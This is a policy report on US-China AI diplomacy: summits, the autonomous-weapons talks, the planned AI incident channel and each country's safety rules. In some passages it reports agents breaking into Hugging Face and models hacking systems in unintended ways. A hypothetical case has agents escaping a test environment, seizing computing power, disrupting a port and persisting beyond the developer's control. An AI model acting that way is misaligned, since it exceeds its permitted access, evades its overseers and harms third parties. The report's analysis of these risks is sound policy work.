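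The two countries split at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which included the principle that humans remain responsible for what military AI does. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present backed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them. The 35 countries endorsed clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing, and sharing information between governments about their oversight of military AI where national security allowed.

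The talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision each time, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, shows how large the majority for binding rules was midway through the review conference in Geneva in November 2026.

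*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over a week of talks. Early in the week, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had been offered as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that was. Early on Saturday the majority gave up on a protocol and asked only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By about 3:30 a.m. both phrases had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

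Press reports disagreed on whether this was progress. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that states had opened a path to an agreement, while Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relayed the Guardian's view that the talks had collapsed. Both descriptions fit, because drafting will start, but the legal status of the result is undecided and every party keeps its veto.

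JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), like Løvold, attributes the missing treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition, and neither blames China. China deserves only limited credit for this. It has said since 2018 that it favors a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covers only weapons with several extreme features at once, such as that humans cannot stop them after launch. Few armies would want such weapons, so the ban would constrain China very little. Because Russia and the United States were objecting, Beijing also had no need to show how much further it would go.

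### The agreements side by side

The table covers texts and decisions since Bletchley. Where a body acted without a vote, "yes" means only that the government did not block the decision. The table includes one agreement not yet mentioned, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty the United States signed in September 2024. China is not a member of the Council of Europe and did not take part in the negotiations. The convention requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, and to report on how they do so, though it exempts national security. It binds only states that ratify it, and the United States has not.

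| Agreement or decision | Date | China | United States | Strongest duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Mar 2024 | Yes | Yes (sponsor) | Stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law (recommendation) |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | No (not invited to the session) | Yes | Support risk-based policies and cooperation on safety science |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | No | Yes | Work toward shared thresholds for severe risk |
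| General Assembly resolution on capacity-building | July 2024 | Yes (sponsor) | Yes | Help developing countries build AI capacity (recommendation) |
| Council of Europe convention | Sept 2024 | No (not in the talks) | Signed, not ratified | Keep government AI within human rights law and report on it |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action | Sept 2024 | No | Yes | Keep humans responsible for military AI |
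| Global Digital Compact | Sept 2024 | Yes | Yes | Set up a UN scientific panel and dialogue |
| Paris statement | Feb 2025 | Yes | No | Promote coordination in AI governance |
| Terms of the UN panel and dialogue | Aug 2025 | Yes | Yes | Hold an annual dialogue and receive the panel's reports |
| APEC AI Initiative | Nov 2025 | Yes | Yes | Review progress each year until 2030 |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Feb 2026 | No | No | Assess and test military AI, and share information on oversight |
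| Appointment of the UN panel | Feb 2026 | Yes | Voted against | None for states |
| New Delhi Declaration | Feb 2026 | Yes | Yes | Build shared understanding |
| WAICO founding agreement | July 2026 | Yes (founder) | No | Cooperate through a new organization |
| APEC Chengdu Statement | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Promote innovation that reduces risks such as scams and misuse |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons | Nov 2026 | Yes | Yes | Draft an instrument of undecided legal force |

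### What explains the pattern

Vague wording doesn't guarantee that both China and the United States will sign an AI agreement, though a common explanation is that they both join vague texts and split over precise ones. All eight agreements that both have joined are soft. But the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which was at least as soft as the Bletchley Declaration, and neither country joined the non-binding A Coruña declaration.

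It is harder to tell whether the two governments will join only if the terms are vague, because nobody has offered both of them a text with firm commitments. The table lists two treaties, but only one of the two powers was ever a realistic member of each. The Seoul Ministerial Statement comes closest to a test on frontier AI, and China did not join it. The APEC initiative fits this theory poorly because both powers accepted annual reviews, although its subject was economic growth. Perhaps the two governments accept specific commitments in general and avoid them mainly where dangerous capabilities are concerned.

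Another possible explanation is that each power prefers forums it can shape. This fits some of China's record fairly well. China sponsors resolutions at the UN, where it can count on many developing countries, and it founded WAICO. Two of its five absences were from processes in which it had no seat. The explanation fits less well with China's joining in Paris and New Delhi, where it was neither host nor organizer, or with its endorsing the first REAIM text but not the second, since the same two countries ran the series. The second text was more detailed, which supports the vagueness theory.

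Under Trump, the United States accepted a statement drafted under a Chinese chair in Chengdu but refused one drafted in Paris by an ally, so control of the forum can't explain its choices.

The third possible explanation is the change of administration in Washington, which the table supports at first sight. All four texts that only the United States joined date from before Trump took office in January 2025, and all three that only China joined came afterwards. REAIM is the closest to a controlled comparison, since the United States endorsed its 2023 and 2024 texts under President Biden and declined a similar one in 2026. The scientific panel provides another comparison, since Biden's government agreed to create it and Trump's voted against its members.

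The pattern is partly misleading. Biden's officials worked through groups of friendly countries, which produced texts that China could not or would not join. Those texts stopped appearing when Washington lost interest. Trump's government also went along with five of the eight entries that both countries joined, more than Biden's did.

The Trump government's choices look more consistent when sorted by what they imply for international bodies. It rejected the Paris statement, whose signatories wanted more coordination in international governance, and the panel, which gives the UN a standing role in judging AI. It accepted the outcomes in New Delhi, where governments affirmed national sovereignty; at APEC, where the texts acknowledged members' "different approaches" to AI policy; and in Geneva, where the United States kept its veto. The exception is the August 2025 resolution on the panel's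 terms, which the government could have forced to a vote but didn't. The A Coruña declaration is also hard to place, because it created no international authority, and American reluctance there may have had more to do with keeping military options open.

The change of administration therefore explains most of the American refusals, but the United States did not simply turn from cooperation to isolation. Trump objects to institutions that might one day tell the United States what to do. A direct arrangement with Beijing doesn't raise that problem, and Trump had already agreed to one when he spoke in Shenzhen two months later. China had the same leader throughout, so explanations for its decisions have to rely more on guest lists and the content of the texts. On frontier AI, the only evidence about the effect of content comes from one afternoon in Seoul.

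## Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have also held bilateral talks on AI. Mid-level diplomats began the talks in May 2024, and the two presidents discussed AI at three meetings between May and November 2026. These talks have produced at most a page of agreed text.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the foreign ministry led for China. Each side explained its view of the risks. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology. The talks ended without a joint statement or a date for another round, and no second round took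 place before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi themselves made more progress in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this point in their published accounts of the meeting. The two leaders also called, in much vaguer terms, for care in developing military AI.

The nuclear commitment required no change in US policy, since the Pentagon had published the same policy in 2022. China probably gave up little as well, because leaders who watch their generals so closely are unlikely to want a computer to control missile launches. But Beijing had suspended arms-control talks with Washington that July, so its willingness to endorse any statement on nuclear weapons had some value.

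The commitment covers only the final decision. An AI system that analyzes radar data and warns a president of incoming missiles could in practice determine that decision, even if a human still gives the order. Outsiders also cannot check compliance, because the evidence lies inside each country's most secret command systems. Still, both governments published the same commitment, which their later meetings have not always achieved.

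### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. He and Xi Jinping agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Trump invited Xi to Washington for the fall, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalize it, Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks, while Stanford specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

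The dialogue took shape in New York on September 20, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees Chinese economic policy, at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, probably with Beijing's awareness, and China had called the charge groundless. Bessent still told reporters after the meeting that the dialogue now existed and that the two sides might meet again in two months. He said the United States had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

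In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the session was part of the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round, and promised that any follow-up would be too. Responsibility for the talks has therefore moved since Geneva from diplomats and security officials to trade negotiators. This has some advantages, since the trade negotiators meet often and Bessent and He can both get a decision from their presidents. But either government can now hold up the AI talks to win concessions on tariffs or chips, and neither man commands the cyber agencies that might detect a serious AI incident or the armed forces that might respond to one.

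Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. Afterwards, each government published its own list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews reproduces the passage on AI from that list. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

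| Point | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
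| Incident channel | "agreed to establish" a channel for "SI incidents" | "agree to establish" a channel for "AI incidents" |

The two passages are otherwise almost identical, so negotiators probably settled on one English draft and each government then adjusted it. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so both counted the New York session as the first. The American "by" would have allowed a meeting in October, whereas the Chinese "in" allowed only November, but the deadline under either wording was the end of November. Both governments agreed to establish the incident channel, and neither wrote that it was already working.

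According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for the technology. The Chinese text published the same weekend does not use the term, and official Chinese accounts were still using "artificial intelligence" two months later. For now the difference hardly matters, because Washington applies its term to all AI. It could matter in a crisis if an official who wanted to avoid an awkward call decided that an "SI incident" must involve a system smarter than people.

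The Chinese ministry listed AI seventh of eight results. Below the numbered list, it separately promised that the two militaries would finish, "as soon as possible", a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The memorandum is not specifically about AI, and neither summary connects it to the incident channel. If an AI system aboard a drone caused a clash at sea, officials would have to work out which of the two arrangements applied.

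Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw value in these modest steps. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he interpreted the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relations. That would be useful because Trump's position was unclear. Around the time of the summit, Trump told reporters that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) appeared on October 2, a week after the summit had produced an agreement to cooperate on some AI safety work. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing had called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

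### Shenzhen and the November round

American specialists had modest hopes for the next round of talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers an October discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both were feasible by November. Sheehan also suggested that technical experts compare notes on how to test a model that may behave differently once it recognizes a test, a problem both countries share. Doing so would not require either government to accept limits on its own AI.

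Bessent raised expectations for the dialogue in a November 10 speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", although the September texts had not mentioned testing.

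Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to improve "communication and coordination" against the safety risks of AI and to keep the technology "under human control". The account describes other matters as agreed, such as an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but presents the AI measures only as Xi's proposal. It does not mention model testing, the incident channel or the military memorandum. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly, but that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

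BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator item from that day, went further and reported that the leaders had agreed on basic rules for AI safety. This probably overstates what happened, because the item does not list any guardrails, and neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks the next day contain the phrase "minimum guardrails".

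There is no public sign that officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November. Either government could argue that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was the promised exchange. If it was, the dialogue has so far been only a topic at other meetings, with no delegation or agenda of its own. Officials may also have met privately, though concealing a meeting that both governments had advertised would be odd, or they may have missed the date. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

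### What Bessent said about military AI

The biggest claim to come out of Shenzhen rests on a television interview Bessent gave CNBC on November 20. He said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he ranked this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. He referred first to "any military decisions", then to AI not being "autonomous for major military actions", and finally said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

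A rule for all military decisions would cover the automatic guns that both countries' warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, which may leave a crew only seconds to react. A rule only for launching major operations would restrict almost nothing that either military does today, since people already make those decisions. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement. An officer who approves a target from a machine's list every few seconds is involved, but he may not be deciding much. Bessent did not say whether a cyberattack counts as a major military operation, although AI agents are already most active in cyberattacks.

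As far as the record shows, Beijing has not publicly confirmed Bessent's account. Xi's phrase about human control in Xinhua's summary concerns AI in general and does not mention armed forces. That is not a denial, since such summaries often leave things out. Neither government has published a text. Bessent did say at one point "when it says that both sides agree", which could refer to a document, but Reuters does not identify one, and he may have been speaking loosely in a live interview. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

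Most likely, the presidents said something along these lines to each other and Bessent described it in firmer terms afterwards. Both governments had already shown caution about written commitments nine months earlier, when they declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at A Coruña. An oral understanding can still influence what officials do, but it is much weaker than the Lima statement because a Chinese officer who wanted to invoke it against a colleague would have no Chinese text to cite.

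### Taking the incident channel apart

Official descriptions of the incident channel have varied. On September 20, Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. The summit texts refer to all "AI incidents", or "SI incidents". By November 10, Bessent was describing a direct channel for "serious incidents". None of these descriptions specifies who will run the channel, what equipment they will use or whether anyone will be on duty at night. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries would need designated points of contact, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, none of which either government has published. He thought the channel could work without strategic trust, because it only requires both sides to accept that they are vulnerable.

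A warning would have to pass through six steps, beginning with detection. Someone must notice that an AI system is doing harm and work out where it came from. That person will usually work for an AI company or a victim, not a government. For example, 700 OpenAI agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If a company investigates for three days before telling its government, the other government will hear three days late, even over a perfect line between capitals. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement is a key missing element. Nothing published about the channel obliges companies to report anything.

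Public descriptions of the threshold for giving notice go no further than the adjectives above, which leave cases like Hugging Face unresolved. An American company's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company based in the United States. This was clearly a serious AI incident, but it is debatable whether it threatened national security, and more debatable whether it concerned Beijing, though Chinese developers publish their models on the site. A low threshold would require each government to disclose many embarrassing failures, while a high one would let it withhold nearly everything. Chan's proposal at Brookings would postpone the problem through "selective sharing", in which the two sides begin with limited information, some of it already public, and add to it over time.

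The contents of the message are also undefined. A useful message would have to describe what the system was doing, which networks it had reached and whether it was still running. It would also need technical details, such as the addresses the attack came from and the flaw it used, so that the recipient could block the attack. But the recipient would also learn from those details how to carry out the same attack. A government might therefore send a warning that was honest but too vague to act on.

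Authentication means establishing that a warning really comes from the other government. This was already hard, and it is harder now that anyone with a laptop can imitate an official's voice. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 is still a useful model. It sent text over a pair of teleprinter links. Each side wrote in its own language, to avoid hasty translation by the sender, and encrypted its messages with keys that its embassy had delivered to the other side beforehand. Operators tested the line every hour. An AI channel between Washington and Beijing could copy all of this at little cost. It could prove who sent a message, though not that the message was true. Neither government has said whether it will adopt these measures.

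The recipient then has to reply, at a minimum to confirm within a fixed time that the warning has reached someone who can act on it. The published texts do not require this, so the sender may never learn whether the warning reached such a person.

Follow-up is the last step and the easiest to neglect. The sender will learn more over the following days and may have to correct its first account. The recipient will want records of what the system did. The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a model for this. It required the two navies to exchange information about collisions and meet each year to review what had gone wrong. It also dealt with the threshold problem by prohibiting particular acts, such as aiming guns at the other navy's ships or staging mock attacks on them, so the two sides did not have to agree on a general definition of danger. A similar list for AI might begin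 with an agent that enters a network in the other country without its operator's permission.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose an American company uses AI agents to search software for flaws. One Friday evening in Washington, Saturday morning in China, some of the agents escape their test environment and look for more computing power. They break into a Chinese logistics company, and from there into the systems that schedule ships and trucks at a large port. The port stops working, though no official in either country ordered any of this.

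The Chinese engineers see a skilled attack arriving from rented servers in Singapore and Virginia, but they cannot see that no government is behind it. Chinese security officials will probably suspect American intelligence first, as American officials would suspect Chinese intelligence if a port in California stopped operating. The company knows that some agents are missing but not where they went. By midnight its engineers have found out and shut down most of the agents, though some copies are still running on machines the company does not control. Its lawyers are discussing whom they have to tell.

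Suppose the company calls the White House. Officials there must decide whether a blocked port is a "serious incident", which seems easy. Deciding what to tell Beijing is harder, because the agents got in through a flaw that nobody else has reported, and an American intelligence agency may want to keep it secret for its own use. If the message leaves out the flaw, Beijing will get an apology but no help in stopping the attack. With the details, Chinese engineers could fix the flaw and see the attack stop. Chinese officials would then have some reason to believe the rest of the message, because a government that had planned the attack would be unlikely to explain how to end it.

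Without that kind of evidence, an honest warning that a private company had lost control of its software would look much like a cover story, because a government whose deliberate attack had gone too far would say the same thing. The channel would therefore be most useful in the first day, if it carried details that engineers could test before China's leaders decided whether to retaliate. A warning sent to a trade ministry with no weekend staff could sit there until Monday, when it would be of little use.

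The problem is worse if the countries are reversed. The agents that shut down a port in California might be running on an open-weight Chinese model that someone in a third country had altered. Neither the developer nor the Chinese government would know about it, so Beijing would have nothing to report. It could only use the channel to answer questions about the model and deny involvement, and Washington might not believe the denial.

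### Whether anyone picks up

The strongest evidence for crisis lines comes from the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one important message from Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded and translated. The hotline opened the next year. On June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft toward the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not take them for an intervention in the war. An AI channel has a very similar purpose, which is to let one government explain a startling event before the other misreads it.

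The Incidents at Sea Agreement also has a good reputation. Dangerous encounters became less common after 1972, and the US and Soviet navies kept up their reviews through the hostile early 1980s. Some of the improvement may have come from the general easing of tensions in the 1970s.

There is less evidence that hotlines help with cyberattacks. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the communication centers they had built for nuclear risks to warn each other about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used that link in October 2016 to complain about Russian interference in the presidential election, and reportedly got a noncommittal answer. The message arrived, but a hotline can do little to stop deliberate interference like Russia's.

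Washington's main difficulty with China in crises has been getting someone to answer its calls. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The two presidents already had a direct line, but Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for about a week. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, American diplomats spent many hours trying to find a Chinese official who would take their calls. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The Chinese ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

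The silence in 2001 may have come from a system in which officials wait for the leadership to settle a position before speaking to foreigners. If so, a duty officer with permission to confirm receipt and ask technical questions would solve part of the problem. But the refusal in 2023 was a political decision, and no procedure can fix that. Beijing had made a similar decision in August 2022, when it cut off several military channels because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. Chinese officials can evidently see an open line as a favor to withdraw when they think Washington has misbehaved, which is when American officials most want it.

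Chinese officials do sometimes answer American calls. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and Li took the call. The two men already knew each other, and no shots had been fired and no plane had crashed.

The 1999, 2001 and 2023 failures all followed an incident for which Beijing blamed the United States. An American AI agent loose in a Chinese port would resemble the Belgrade bombing much more than Milley's call. The military memorandum might help, but the two defense ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, so they don't lack equipment. A civilian precedent is also discouraging. Barack Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to set up a hotline for cybercrime cases and hold regular ministerial meetings, but the meetings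 lapsed after 2017.

Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and the naval reviews support them. The easiest way to start is with routine test messages, as Moscow and Washington did in 1963. A message sent at an unannounced hour, with a deadline for the reply, would reveal no secrets, and each government would quickly learn whether the other had put anyone on duty.

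## What each government says it wants, and how far the other believes it

Whether Washington or Beijing would act on a warning from the other depends partly on what each thinks the other wants from AI. Speeches are weak evidence of what a government wants because it gives up nothing by making them. The rules it sets for its own companies are better evidence, since they require some sacrifice and foreigners can often see whether companies follow them.

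### What China requires of its own developers

At the White House on September 24, 2026, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) described the two presidents' remarks as their first joint response to warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi's 2023 initiative had already called for human control, so his position has at least been steady.

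China regulates AI services more tightly than the US federal government does. Its main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. Before a company offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion, it must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The 2023 draft standard with its 1,000 test questions was revised and became a national standard in November 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

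Chinese developers spend time and money complying with these rules, but the rules mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public. They don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not serving the public either, so the Interim Measures might not cover a similar accident inside a Chinese company.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to the concerns in the Bletchley Declaration. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and released a second version a year later. The framework warns that AI could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and that humans could lose control of advanced systems. It is only guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding, but its article on AI only commits the state in general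 terms to better risk monitoring and oversight. None of these documents requires a developer to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or to withhold the model if it could.

The evidence on whether Chinese developers run such tests anyway is thin and mostly from 2025. In July of that year the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, graded seven developers in its AI Safety Index. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with bioterrorism. Of the other four, Meta and xAI each got a D overall, and the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, each got an F. In the December edition, DeepSeek and Zhipu rose to a D, level with Meta and xAI, and Alibaba, a new addition, got a D-.

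Two or three companies are a very small sample. The index also depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that gave its results only to the Chinese regulator could score as badly as one that ran no tests. Zhipu's record is easier to judge because it promised in Seoul to publish its thresholds for severe risk. In December 2025 the American evaluator METR listed twelve companies with published policies of this kind, and none was Chinese.

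China does have people who can do this work. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models in seven areas of severe risk, including cyberattack, biology and deception. It found that no model had crossed its "red lines", although some were capable enough to need stronger safeguards. So a lack of skill probably doesn't explain why the companies published so little. Xi's concern about control may well be sincere, since the Communist Party has reason to fear a system that nobody controls. But the rules described here do not yet require China's leading developers to do much to reduce the risk of losing control.

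### What the United States requires of its own

In September 2026, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Shortly before his talks with Xi that month, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times interpreted as continued opposition to guardrails.

Trump's government has still made some safety policy, nearly all of it voluntary. An executive order of June 2 led to a voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models. On September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other groups in asking Trump to publish the framework. They objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to the models.

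On September 29, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, as models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently done.

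The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

The White House published the accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company should also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December requirement for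 an auditor by signing a contract, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything.

In the United States, the firmest duties on AI developers come from state law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. But the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's summary of the proposal, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA collected it in July.

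China's binding national rules therefore mostly miss the severe risks, while Washington has promises that address those risks but no penalty for breaking them. The two governments also differ less on regulation than their speeches suggest. In 2026 all G20 members, including China, endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed text that favors light regulation and advises against new AI agencies.

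### What Anthropic and OpenAI said about China

Amodei announced in September 2026 that Anthropic would support a slower pace of AI development. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up work on its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could go wrong. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

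According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". He wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were carefully preventing, and that if the projects avoided those risks, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

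Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down much more than about China. In January he had written that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies stopped or slowed. In the same essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. Anthropic, his company, had already taken a similar line. Chhabra (2025), testifying on its behalf, told the Senate that it had barred companies majority-owned from China, wherever they are based.

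OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei within days and said his company would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). His language about China was much milder. On September 13 he posted, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." ABC News cited the post in its account of competition with China, and a Chinese report by 凤凰网, *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026), translated the phrase as competitive pressure on the United States, but Altman could also have meant pressure from other American companies. He said AI companies needed Washington's help with international coordination, and OpenAI later called on governments "worldwide" to open secure channels for sharing information about threats.

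Both companies would profit if Washington kept Chinese rivals out of their markets. That is a reason to check their claims about China, but it doesn't make them wrong.

### Does slowing down hand the lead to China?

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. The objection in his title holds only if American developers slow down, Chinese developers don't, China takes the lead, that lead gives China decisive power over other countries, and that outcome is worse than whatever an unslowed American effort would risk.

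Whether China would take the lead depends on how long the slowdown lasts. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A six-week delay at every American company would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead, or a third of a four-month one. A delay at Anthropic alone may not shorten the American lead at all, because its American competitors can carry on. A two-year halt would be far longer than any current estimate of the lead.

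If Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, they might also slow down without meaning to. A government would be unwise to count on this, but it means Amodei's limit could be too strict, because the limit is based on every month of delay being a month of lost lead.

Bauschard, a debate teacher who replied within days to Amodei's essay, asks what a lead would be worth. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country could have the best model while its rival had better robots or more factories. A drone fleet needs minerals, assembly lines and trained units as well as software. He thinks the lead that matters is a specific gap that changes what one country can do to another, such as the ability to launch an attack the other can't detect or recover from.

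This argument works well against Amodei's example of drones. It works less well for cyberattacks, which need no factories, and where a model that is a few months better might find flaws that defenders have not yet fixed. The fear of a Chinese lead is therefore most plausible for cyberattacks, but that lead also currently looks most distant there, because the British and American test found the leading American models furthest ahead of Kimi K3 in that field.

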